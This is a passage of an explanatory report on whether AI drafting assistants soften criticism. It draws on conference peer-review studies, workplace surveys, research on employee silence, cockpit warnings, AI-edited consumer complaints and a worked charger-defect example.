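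The evidence for these changes in content is limited. At NeurIPS, AI-assisted reviews contained slightly less summary, and little else changed. The comparison reviews also came from earlier years, so changes in the papers or in reviewing habits could explain part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues also report that AI assistance made reviewers' recommendations modestly more informative, but their data hardly support this. They counted how often AI-assisted reviews mentioned topics such as motivation or clarity and correlated those counts with the scores. No correlation was stronger than 0.06, so no topic explained even half a percent of the variation in scores. They didn't calculate the same correlations for reviews written without AI, so they had no baseline for measuring an improvement.

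AI reviews also emphasize different faults. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, human reviewers were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. One possible reason is that a person who gets confused knows the explanation failed, whereas a model may follow it without trouble. If so, a colleague who lets AI write the whole review of a plan may fail to mention that the plan is confusing to human readers.

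AI also appears to make reviews of the same paper more alike. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in the reviews closest in content to the average review of the same paper than in those furthest from it. If the AI supplied the opinions as well as the wording, an area chair with four reviews has fewer than four independent judgments.

### How far the findings apply to offices

Reviewers choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from the rest. Liang and colleagues estimated more AI use in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews whose writers reported little confidence, and among reviewers who later replied less in discussions. A hurried reviewer might be lenient toward a weak paper even without AI, because they would have to justify a low score with reasons the authors will probably dispute.

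Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't solve this problem, because the reviewers still differ. Differences in stated confidence probably explain little of the gap found by Sharma and colleagues. On papers without detected AI use, confidence averaged 3.61 out of 5 in AI-assisted reviews and 3.66 in the others. But they had no measure of how hurried or kind the reviewers were. A better study would compare the same people's reviews with and without AI, or assign AI drafts at random. The ICLR 2025 trial assigned AI comments at random, which barely changed scores, but it didn't offer reviewers a draft.

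Reviewers also face different social pressures from office workers. Authors don't learn who reviewed their paper, and the reviewer doesn't have to face them at work. Area chairs and fellow reviewers can see the reviewer's name, but concern for reputation is a reason to be careful rather than gentle. Because reviewers have less reason than colleagues to soften criticism themselves, AI may have more bluntness to remove from their reviews than from office messages, which workers may already have softened before opening the assistant. On the other hand, someone who dreads upsetting a colleague may be more willing to accept a draft that is too kind. The 0.25-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how AI changes criticism at work, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

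Peer review also can't show whether AI encourages people to speak up. Someone who agrees to review a paper has to write something, but an employee who notices a flaw in a colleague's plan can stay silent.

The evidence comes almost entirely from computer science, where people adopted these tools early and conferences are fairly tolerant of them. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed publication rules and found that 28 of 48 leading medical journals banned reviewers from using AI, compared with 13 of 63 conferences on AI and related fields. Workplaces probably differ from one another at least as much.

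Conferences also have safeguards that most offices lack. If one review is too kind, an area chair can look at its score and read two or three other reviews of the same paper. The colleague who receives a softened note about the March refunds has only the note. The same leniency could therefore do more harm at work than at ICLR. A critic can partly make up for this by stating the verdict separately from the explanation, for example by heading the note "Must fix before this goes out", and not having the assistant rewrite that line.

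## Performance reviews and difficult emails at work: surveys, interviews and company practice

Companies keep performance reviews and internal email private, but surveys show roughly how many workers use AI for this kind of writing, and a few large employers have described what uses they allow. In interviews, some workers have explained why they use AI for difficult messages and why they don't mention it.

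### How many workers use AI to write

About three in ten American workers get help from AI with some of their writing. In March 2026, 32% said they had used it at work to write communications, documentation or instructions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Gallup's survey gives a similar figure. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reported that 52% of workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of the year and that 51% of those users wrote or edited with it, which makes

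0.52 × 0.51 ≈ 27%

of all workers. The share who use it for criticism must be smaller, since both figures also cover reports, manuals and routine replies.

Polls that companies run for publicity can give much higher figures for AI use. Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?* found that two thirds of respondents used AI for work communication every week. Gallup found that only 30% of workers use AI for anything at least a few times a week, so the poll probably reached people who were unusually keen on AI. Among its respondents, 52% of senior leaders used AI for communication several times a day, compared with 22% of employees who don't manage anyone. A quarter of those who used AI for work messages thought their writing now sounded more generic.

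Polishing seems to be at least as common as drafting from scratch. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of workers who had used chatbots at work had used them to edit text, and 47% to draft it. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in ChatGPT's own usage data from 2025, and about two thirds of those were requests to modify existing text. These requests included summaries and critiques as well as polishing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example of an art teacher who has a chatbot "clean up" her messages to parents.

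Newer data from OpenAI show a similar pattern. Creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use in early 2026, though its share was falling, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that in September, writing was still more common in use at work than outside it. Both sources cover only individual accounts, not those companies buy for their staff.

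Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans. Workers said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and mostly redid or heavily reworked 5%. The survey covered ten kinds of task, including data analysis and software design, so the figures for email could differ. If they are similar, most of the softening that an assistant introduces will reach the recipient. But a minor edit can matter a great deal, since the woman who found the budget error would need only three words to put back "Don't send this."

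Some software also lets users choose a tone by clicking a button. Apple's Writing Tools, introduced in 2024, can make a message friendlier, more professional or more concise. A friendlier rewrite could add polite hedges to a criticism. Grammarly has suggested cutting phrases such as "I think" to sound more confident, which could delete a doubt the writer really has. In Chen and Chen's tests, asking for a more professional message removed more of the tone than any other request.

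### Why people ask AI for help with hard messages

In a 2025 poll by ZeroBounce, which sells email services, 35% of employees said they had used AI to draft or edit a sensitive message, according to TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*.

In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) asked 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, why they consulted AI about difficult conversations. Many said that it didn't judge them or lose patience when they repeated a question. One man felt embarrassed asking other people for help, as if he owed them a favor. Participants also wanted an outside opinion on whether they were in the wrong, but their friends tended to take their side. Many turned to AI only when they had run out of other ideas.

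Wan and Hwang studied people who asked an assistant for a strategy and then wrote the message themselves, mostly to partners, friends and family. An employee who is nervous about her boss might consult an assistant for the same reasons they did, and also because she worries that a colleague would repeat what she said. When people use an assistant this way, the effect on candor depends on the advice. The assistant might tell the employee to raise a refund error before Monday, or it might suggest letting the matter go.

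AI can also help people who put off writing. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) tested ResQ, a tool that asks the user questions about an incoming email and helps turn the answers into a reply. Participants who used it over five days said that it made replies easier to start and that they procrastinated less. One could now answer long emails even when tired. This modestly supports the release prediction, because some criticism is lost when a busy person never answers "Any concerns about the plan?" But the participants were replying to messages, and much criticism at work has to be offered without anyone asking for it.

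### Why they hide it

Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals who used AI for work at least once a week. Some hid their use because they feared disapproval. A trainee solicitor didn't tell older colleagues because she thought they would look down on it. A cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because her employer's AI policies were still in draft.

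Others removed the signs of AI because they thought its writing was mediocre and saw their ability to improve it as proof of their expertise. A lecturer checked his own writing against the guidelines for catching students who rely on AI, and cut words such as "delves" and "underscores."

Editing to hide AI use and editing for quality could affect criticism differently. Cutting "delves" makes the AI harder to spot but doesn't restore anything the AI removed. Editing for quality may do more good. One participant, who writes bids for contracts, complained that ChatGPT doesn't understand "what points to emphasise." Someone with that complaint might notice that the most serious problem was in the fourth paragraph and move it back to the top.

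Either way, the reader loses a clue that AI was involved, which slows the learning that the predicted adaptation depends on. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and some of the stigma may have faded since.

### How many managers use it for reviews

Figures on managers' use of AI come mainly from vendor polls. In a Headway poll of 1,000 managers, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, and 27% had used it to help with uncomfortable conversations, according to TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* (October 2026).

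The article describes this as a drop from 41% a year earlier, which appears to be ZeroBounce's figure for managers who had used AI to draft or revise a review. MarketingProfs reports that only 250 managers took part in that poll, so the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points even if ZeroBounce had picked them at random. The two companies also asked different questions, so comparing their results can't show whether use is falling. The polls suggest that at least a third of managers have tried using AI for reviews, but they don't measure how often managers use it or for how much of the text.

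Resume Builder reported much higher figures, but they cover only managers who already use AI to manage their teams. Of those managers, 91% use it to assess performance and 88% to draft performance improvement plans, the formal documents that list what employees must fix to keep their jobs.

Official tools for reviews are probably less common. In December 2025, SHRM, an HR association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals. Only 39% worked in an HR department that had adopted AI, and recruiting was the most common use. Many managers may therefore be pasting their notes about employees into whatever chatbot they have.

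### What large employers allow

JPMorgan decided in 2025 to let managers write reviews with AI help. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) notes that many managers elsewhere were already doing so, with or without permission. Some executives and management experts it consulted thought employees might get more useful feedback this way than from a boss working alone.

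In its guidelines, JPMorgan warns managers that its internal chatbot can't replace human judgment and bars them from using it to assign performance scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Law's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). This keeps the manager's verdict separate from the AI-assisted text, so an employee who gets a low score knows that something is wrong even if the written review is warm.

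The rule protects the score less well if the manager reads the draft before choosing a score. A manager who was going to give a 2 out of 5 might settle on a 3 after reading a fluent account of the employee's strengths. Managers could avoid this by choosing the score before opening the chatbot.

Citi's Performance Assist drafts evaluations using data from across the bank, and a Boston Consulting Group assistant reportedly cuts the time spent writing reviews by 40% (Dellarocas, 2026, *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*). *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* (Dunham, 2026) describes commercial products that draft review summaries from Slack messages, project trackers and records of employees' goals, and that flag moments when a manager should offer coaching.

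With tools like these, unlike with polishing, there is no blunter original. David Walton, an employment lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, advises companies to have AI improve text a person has written instead of giving it disorganized notes and asking for a full review. His concern is discrimination lawsuits, but the advice makes sense for candor too, because a manager who supplies only notes leaves it to the model to assess how good or bad the employee's year was.

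### The model that almost never gave the lowest rating

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5 mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the scale had ordinary labels, from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", the model gave about 60% of them the middle rating, "Meets Expectations", and almost none the lowest. Human managers also tend to favor the middle rating and avoid the lowest.

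They then told the model what each number meant. A 5 was for the best 20% of these chief executives, a 4 for the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20%. About 100 people should have received a 1, but the model gave it to only one (0.2%). It gave a 2 to only 3.4%. Ratings that followed the instructions would have averaged 3, but the model's averaged 3.57, higher than with the ordinary labels (3.41).

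A lack of information could explain part of this, because the model received only each person's name and company, and a rater who knows little about someone might sensibly choose the middle. But that would make very high ratings as rare as very low ones, and the model gave far more high ratings than low ones. Rilke and Sliwka suggest, but didn't test, that models learn to favor high ratings from their training text, because people tend to write favorably about leaders and avoid harsh judgments.

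When the model rated five chief executives at once, the scores were more spread out, but only 0.8% got the lowest rating, and the average rose slightly. The method worked better with job applications that the researchers had generated at different levels of quality. When the model rated five applications together with a target distribution, its ratings came quite close to the target. However, it still tended to avoid putting applications in the bottom 20%, according to *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary by IZA@LISER, the research network that published the paper.

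The model's leniency disappeared when it had data on workers' output. In an earlier experiment, people rated online workers from imperfect but objective samples of their work, and were too generous when the rating determined a worker's bonus. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5 mini the same information. Its ratings were much more accurate than the human ones and showed no leniency, whether or not the researchers mentioned the bonus. They were close to the best possible estimates from the samples.

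This suggests that it matters how specific a manager's notes are. "Could be more reliable" doesn't show how bad the problem is, so the model has to infer it and may well understate it. There is much less to infer from "Missed four of eleven deadlines, and two clients complained."

The experiments used one small model and measured ratings, not written reviews. A model that scores people too high might still point out serious faults, as GPT-5 often did with conference papers. But an employee who reads an accurate list of faults under a generous summary may not realize that her job is at risk.

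### Dellarocas's alternative: collect evidence instead of polishing

Dellarocas argues that companies use AI on the wrong part of the review process. Managers' reviews were unreliable long before AI, because managers remember selectively, have favorites and differ in how well they tell a story. Polishing the writing with AI fixes none of these problems and makes a careless review sound as confident and thorough as a careful one, so a promotion committee finds it harder to tell which managers knew what they were talking about.

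He would have AI search for records of what people did. A manager would ask for the memo in which an employee caught a flawed assumption, or the report on how she rescued a failing project, instead of a better paragraph about her "strategic thinking". The committee would read the documents themselves. Managers could ask employees, "What moment this quarter best revealed your strategic thinking?" instead of asking them to rate that skill.

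Under the proposal, every item would link to its source so that a manager could check it, and AI would never produce ratings. Employees would see the evidence first and choose what to include. The search would cover formal documents such as project plans and design decisions, but not private messages.

The idea fits Rilke and Sliwka's results well, since evidence made the model accurate. But it is only a proposal, and it seems better suited to recognizing good work than to criticizing bad work. If employees choose which documents go into their reviews, few will include an email in which they sent a client the wrong budget. A company could let managers add documents too and give employees a right of reply, but employees would then lose some of the control that makes the search tolerable to them.

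Using everyday work documents in performance reviews could also make those documents less candid. Reports on failed projects are useful because their writers admit what went wrong. An engineer who knows that such a report may turn up in her next review has a reason to describe her mistake more gently, perhaps with an assistant's help. Mentoring over lunch leaves no written record, so quiet colleagues who help in person could look worse than those who do everything by email.

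### How a company could measure the effect

These surveys and interviews don't show whether reviews have become less informative, because none of them compares the reviews themselves. A company introducing a review tool could find out fairly cheaply. It would give the tool to randomly chosen departments a year before the others, and keep the reviews and scores from both years. Readers who couldn't see the scores would then guess them from the text. Less accurate guesses for the departments with the tool would suggest that their reviews had become less informative.

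Suppose the correlation between guesses and real scores was 0.60 in all departments before the tool arrived. A year later, it is 0.45 in the departments with the tool and 0.58 in those without it. The estimated effect of the tool is

(0.45 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.60) = −0.13.

Subtracting the change in the other departments removes the effects of company-wide changes, such as a new review form. The company should also let some readers practice on AI-assisted reviews with the scores attached. If practice brought the accuracy of their guesses back to 0.58, the tool would have changed how reviews convey the scores without making them less informative.

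The scores themselves might become kinder or more bunched together once managers use the tool, so it would help to have each manager record a confidential score before writing anything. Comparing it with the final score would also show which managers changed their minds after reading the draft.

Email would be harder to study, because employees would have to agree to let researchers see it. Volunteers could save the original and polished versions of a criticism and privately rate how serious the problem was. The recipient could guess that rating after reading the message.

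## From single messages to corrected errors: research on speaking up

A reader who understands exactly how serious a problem is may still do nothing about it. For an organization to correct an error, someone must notice it, decide to speak up and put it into words. Someone who can fix it must then understand the message, believe it and act.

A drafting assistant could plausibly help or harm at every step, but researchers have tested some of these effects much more directly than others:

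| Step | How an assistant could help | How it could harm | What researchers have tested with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | It can check figures and ask questions | Polish makes flawed work look finished | Reviewers flagged fewer flaws in a polished proposal |
| Deciding to speak | It saves effort and offers a tactful way to begin | It may advise the writer to let the matter go | Graders commented more often on homework when they had AI drafts, but warnings to a boss remain untested |
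| Wording the message | It can ask for missing details | It can delete the severity, the doubts or the request | Many rewriting tests, few of them on criticism at work |
| Being understood | It can put the main point first | Different problems may sound alike | Mostly AI readers, or people reading other kinds of text |
| Being believed | Professional wording can make the sender seem competent | Readers who know about the AI may doubt that the sender means it | Experiments with imaginary colleagues |
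| Getting action | A clear request is easy to act on | A vague one is easy to postpone | Customers' complaints to financial firms, but not warnings inside an organization |

Most research on speaking up involved no AI. It can show where warnings get lost, but any conclusions about drafting assistants are inferences.

### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked.

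Much of what they had kept to themselves involved errors or the causes of errors. More than a third had said nothing about a colleague's or boss's poor work, and about as many had kept quiet about problems with how the organization ran. One man at a nonprofit said his colleagues generally didn't tell the project directors when they saw "holes in the research process."

The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

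| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A feeling that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
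| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

Milliken and colleagues' categories of reasons for staying silent don't include being unable to find the words. This counts against the idea that a writing tool would get people to voice much of the criticism they now withhold. But trouble finding the words may lie behind some of the other reasons. Someone who worries about sounding like a complainer might speak up if she knew how to raise the problem without sounding like one.

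Tact could plausibly help with three of the reasons on the list: fear of being labeled, fear of damaging a relationship and worry about upsetting someone. Between 30% and 77.5% of the interviewees gave at least one of these reasons, depending on how many gave more than one.

These percentages are rough because the study covered only 40 people, all MBA students. It also asked whether people had ever kept quiet, which doesn't show how many errors go unreported. Other evidence suggests the problem is widespread. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

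### Fear and futility

Researchers disagree about whether fear or futility keeps more people quiet. Rosen, in *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, cites a 2022 meta-analysis as evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. *Employee voice*, a guide from CIPD, the British professional body for HR, also notes that some research ranks futility as the stronger barrier. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned futility slightly more often than punishment, but less often than worries about labels and relationships. So the disagreement may be partly about whether a worry like "they'll think I'm difficult" counts as fear.

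Fear and futility seem to affect different behavior. In her later review of 158 papers, Morrison gives particular weight to a meta-analysis and six-month study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan. They found that how much people speak up depends mostly on whether they expect to have an impact, while how much they hold back depends mostly on whether they feel safe.

The same person can speak up often and also hold back often. An article from RSM, a Dutch business school, describes an employee who often offers ideas while keeping many others to herself. She might propose a better template for the monthly budget and never mention that last month's budget was wrong.

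A company that introduced a drafting assistant and then counted suggestions could therefore see a large increase even if people withheld as many warnings as before. Similarly, according to a summary of Morrison's review, employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb the group's harmony. Reporting a problem also tends to make people more anxious, whereas suggesting an improvement tends to make them proud.

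An assistant might make people feel safer, as AI paraphrasing did for people writing anonymous reviews of employers, but it can't give them more power. NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which a sense of having little power was an important reason for silence.

Wording can do even less about futility. If a boss acts on 2% of warnings, an assistant that doubled that rate would raise it to 4%, and few people would find that worth an awkward conversation. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees said the trouble was his superiors' inability to hear him, not his ability to communicate, and asked, "how hard do you push?"

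One exception is that some people may conclude their boss never listens when in fact he never understood what they were asking for. Clearer wording could help them, and one success might persuade them to try again. Rosen reports that employees speak up more after managers endorse their ideas and less after managers reject them. A considerate explanation makes people feel safer about speaking up again after a rejection. A drafting assistant might therefore help a manager who has to write that explanation, although none of these studies tested this. It could also do harm if it made it easy for managers to send warm replies to warnings they had no intention of looking into.

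### Directness and courtesy

How someone words a suggestion can affect whether their boss agrees. In *Say it as it is*, Lam, Lee and Sui (2019) ran one experiment and two field studies to test whether managers respond better to explicit suggestions or to questions and hints. Either could work better, because an explicit suggestion is clearer but also more threatening.

In two studies in the United States, directness helped employees win managers' endorsement for their suggestions when the employees were credible. In a third study, in China, it helped when they were polite. The results fit the idea that courtesy and clarity work well together. By this standard, a drafting assistant that adds thanks and an apology but keeps "please don't send this until the total is fixed" should do no harm, but one that turns the request into a question removes the directness.

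However, the evidence on politeness comes from one country and the evidence on credibility from another, so it is unclear whether politeness would help a blunt employee in Chicago as much as it helped the employees studied. Managers' endorsement is also an imperfect measure of error correction, because a manager can endorse a bad suggestion, or endorse a good one and then forget it.

The best tone also depends on how close the employee and supervisor are, physically or socially. In three experiments on how supervisors respond to suggestions, Schreurs, Hamstra and Davidson (2019, *What's in a word?*) found that polite, formal wording worked better when the employee was distant, for example in another location, while casual wording worked better when the employee was close. They argue that a message whose style fits the relationship is easier to process and therefore more persuasive.

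If that is right, an assistant that makes every message equally professional would help an analyst who writes to headquarters in another country but slightly hurt one who writes to the manager at the next desk. Schreurs and colleagues also note that polite language tends to be more tentative, with words like "would" and "could". A manager may like such a message and still underestimate how sure the employee is.

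Several things besides tone affect how managers respond. Rosen's review recommends raising an issue early in a project, proposing a solution along with the problem, and finding a colleague to support the idea publicly. Managers also tend to give more credit to high-status employees, even if lower-status ones speak up more often. An assistant could remind a writer to propose a solution, but one that only polishes the text wouldn't.

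Managers tend to react less favorably when employees raise concerns in front of others, apparently because the managers worry about their own image. Yet employees who usually speak up in public seem better able to bring about change in the long run. The RSM article suggests keeping some criticism public because private conversations deprive the group of the chance to think the problem through together. An assistant that sees only the text of an email can't determine whether the boss will read it alone or with others copied in, so the writer has to judge for herself whether the message suits its audience.

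### Warnings in the cockpit

Cockpit recorders give researchers a rare chance to study what people said shortly before an error had terrible consequences. In the 1980s, linguists used transcripts of these recordings to study mitigation, their term for softening a statement with hints, questions and polite phrases. Crew members softened their statements to superiors more than superiors did when speaking to them. Crew members' suggestions to the captain and attempts to raise a new topic were more likely to fail when softened.

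This is the closest evidence that softening a warning can keep an organization from correcting an error, but it doesn't prove that the softening caused the failures. A first officer may hint more when the captain has a temper or the evidence is weak, and in either case the captain might have rejected a plain statement too. Other research has also found more softening among crews with good safety performance. Both findings could be true if captains in good crews pick up hints that other captains miss.

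Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, tested a common explanation for accidents, that somebody saw the danger but was afraid to mention it. They analyzed 172 cockpit transcripts containing 14,128 turns of conversation. Crew members spoke up in 170 of the 172 accidents, whereas earlier research suggested that people raise only about 44% of their safety concerns. Noort and colleagues had expected a difference because people have an unusually strong reason to speak when they may be about to die.

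Responses to the warnings varied more. Psych Safety's *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* explains that the researchers coded the responses in the three turns after each warning. Poor listening and power distance (how far a culture accepts inequalities of power) both helped explain differences in how crews spoke up. Changes in speaking up and listening over the decades suggest that teamwork training had some success, but only in cultures with low power distance.

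The figure of 170 out of 172 doesn't show whether speaking up prevents crashes, because the study included only accidents and so left out flights on which a warning saved everyone. In the accidents, the odds that someone had spoken up were 85 to 1. If speaking up halved the risk of a crash, silent crews would crash twice as often, so the odds across all flights in similar danger would have to be 170 to 1, meaning that someone spoke up on 99.4% of them. The data are therefore consistent with speaking up having no effect or halving the risk, provided that nearly every crew in serious danger says something. They do show that complete silence is not the usual problem in fatal emergencies.

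A later study, *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), partly addresses this gap by including flights that ended safely. It analyzed 45 transcripts from before crashes and near misses. When crew members engaged with a warning, the team could build a shared and accurate understanding of the danger, which may have helped to avert an accident. In an office, this would mean answering a warning about a wrong total with "How far off is it?" instead of "Thanks, noted."

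People can also speak up but hold back part of what they know. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *The sounds of safety silence*, call this muted safety voice. An AI assistant could accidentally produce something similar if a writer describes her whole concern and the draft includes only part of it. She would believe she had given a warning, and the email record would support that belief.

Offices differ from cockpits in ways that affect both the risk and the remedy. A captain who hears a hint can ask about it immediately, and the first officer's voice may reveal how worried he is. Someone reading an email can't hear the writer's tone and may not reply for days. But the writer may have time to check whether the assistant kept the point, while a crew in the last minutes of a flight has no time to review its wording.

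### Polished complaints that got results

The best evidence that AI writing can change a real decision comes from customers rather than employees. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1,134,512 complaints about financial firms that Americans submitted to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from March 2015 to March 2024. The records show whether the firm offered any relief, monetary or otherwise.

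The researchers classified a complaint as AI-assisted if a detector scored it at 99% or higher. The share of such complaints rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by March 2024. After the release, firms offered relief in 49.3% of AI-assisted cases and 39.9% of those that appeared to be written by people.

People who use AI might have better cases. Shin and colleagues therefore used two characteristics of the customer's zip code as instrumental variables: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If they affect relief only through their effect on AI use, they can help separate the effect of AI from the effect of who chooses to use it.

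On that assumption, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), an increase of about a sixth over the 39.9% success rate of human-written complaints. The analysis also controlled for the type of complaint and the content of the text. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, neither zip code characteristic predicted relief, which supports the assumption. The assumption could still be wrong if AI led people in some areas to submit complaints they would not otherwise have written, and if those complaints differed from the rest.

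Three experiments avoid this problem by keeping the facts of each complaint the same. Participants imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Some complaints were originals, and ChatGPT had edited others to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional.

| Participants | Gain from ChatGPT's editing |
|---|---|
| 301 Americans | 0.31 points |
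| 303 Americans with a degree and experience in finance | 0.32 points |
| 406 Americans with experience in finance, reading originals and edits of similar length | 0.17 points |

These gains are larger than they look, because in a pilot study, complaints that had won money from the firm in real life scored only 0.53 points higher than those that hadn't. The gain from editing was about 60% of that difference in the first two experiments and about a third in the last. The last experiment used different complaints and only edits for clarity, so length may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

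The study supports the release prediction in one respect. In its statistical model, people who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief appeared more likely to use AI. Early use was also concentrated in areas where more residents spoke another language at home. AI may therefore help most where a good case would otherwise fail because of how it was written.

The study is good evidence that making a message clearer can bring action, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of softening it. In another pilot study, people who imagined writing complaints cared most about improving clarity, coherence and professionalism, and less about politeness. A complaint to a bank also makes a specific request, and the customer has little to fear from whoever reads it.

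More relief doesn't necessarily mean fewer uncorrected errors, either. If editing changes decisions when the facts are the same, some customers lose good cases because they wrote badly, and good writing may win some weak ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike. The data also can't show how individual complaint handlers changed their habits as AI became common. If they learned to pay less attention to polish, as employers on Freelancer.com did, its advantage would have shrunk.

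### A warning about a defective charger

Suppose an engineer tests a new phone charger three days before her company ships the first 5,000. She writes to the product manager:

"Three of the 40 chargers I tested got hot enough to melt the casing. That could start a fire. I think it's the connector, but I haven't confirmed that. Hold Friday's shipment."

She thinks the note sounds abrupt and asks an assistant to improve it. The result could keep everything that matters, or it could lose the severity, the evidence or the request:

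| Result | What the manager reads | What he might do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | "Thanks for all your work on the launch, and I'm sorry to raise this so late. Three of the 40 chargers I tested got hot enough to melt the casing, which could start a fire. I think it's the connector, but I haven't confirmed that. Please hold Friday's shipment." | Stop the shipment and ask how soon she can confirm the cause |
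| Severity lost | "Three of the 40 chargers I tested ran warmer than expected, possibly because of the connector. Could we hold Friday's shipment?" | Decide that a little extra warmth doesn't justify a delay |
| Evidence lost | "I have serious concerns about fire safety and would ask that we hold Friday's shipment." | Wonder whether she has found something or is just nervous |
| Request lost | "Three of the 40 chargers I tested got hot enough to melt the casing, which could start a fire. I wanted to make sure you had visibility of this." | Assume that she is already dealing with it |

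The polite version that keeps all of her content is about 50% longer than her original and should work at least as well. Its request is still direct, which is consistent with the findings of Lam and colleagues.

The manager can use the evidence in her note to estimate the risk. Three failures in 40 is 7.5%, which would mean about 375 dangerous chargers in the shipment. If she picked the 40 at random, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.6% to 20%, or roughly 80 to 1,000 chargers. Even 80 would be a good reason to wait. With only the phrase "serious concerns", he has to rely on what he thinks of her judgment, which may be enough if she has been right for ten years but not if she joined in the spring.

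Her doubt about the connector matters as well. In rewriting tests, models often turned a possible cause into a definite one. If that happened here, the company might replace 5,000 connectors, ship the chargers and then discover that the fault was in the circuit board.

Rewriting tests make all of these losses plausible, but the effects on the manager are inferences from research without AI.

A rough calculation shows how the steps combine. Imagine 100 engineers who have each found a defect like this. Without AI, suppose that 50 of them speak up, that managers understand 90% of the warnings, believe 80% of those they understand, and act on 75% of those they believe. The number of defects fixed is

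100 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 27.

If an assistant persuades ten more engineers to speak up without making managers less likely to understand, believe or act on the warnings, the number of corrected errors rises to about 32. If it also makes the warnings so mild that managers understand only 60% of them, the number falls to about 22, even though more people are speaking up than before. Leaving out the request for action could do as much damage. If managers understood 90% of the warnings but acted on only half of those they believed, the number would again be about 22.

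In a company where managers act on 10% of the warnings they believe, unaided engineers would get fewer than four defects fixed. Ten more warnings would add less than one fix. If the managers began acting on 75%, the total would rise to 27, even if the emails stayed the same. The calculation also treats each defect independently, but an engineer whose warning led to no action in March may not write another in June.
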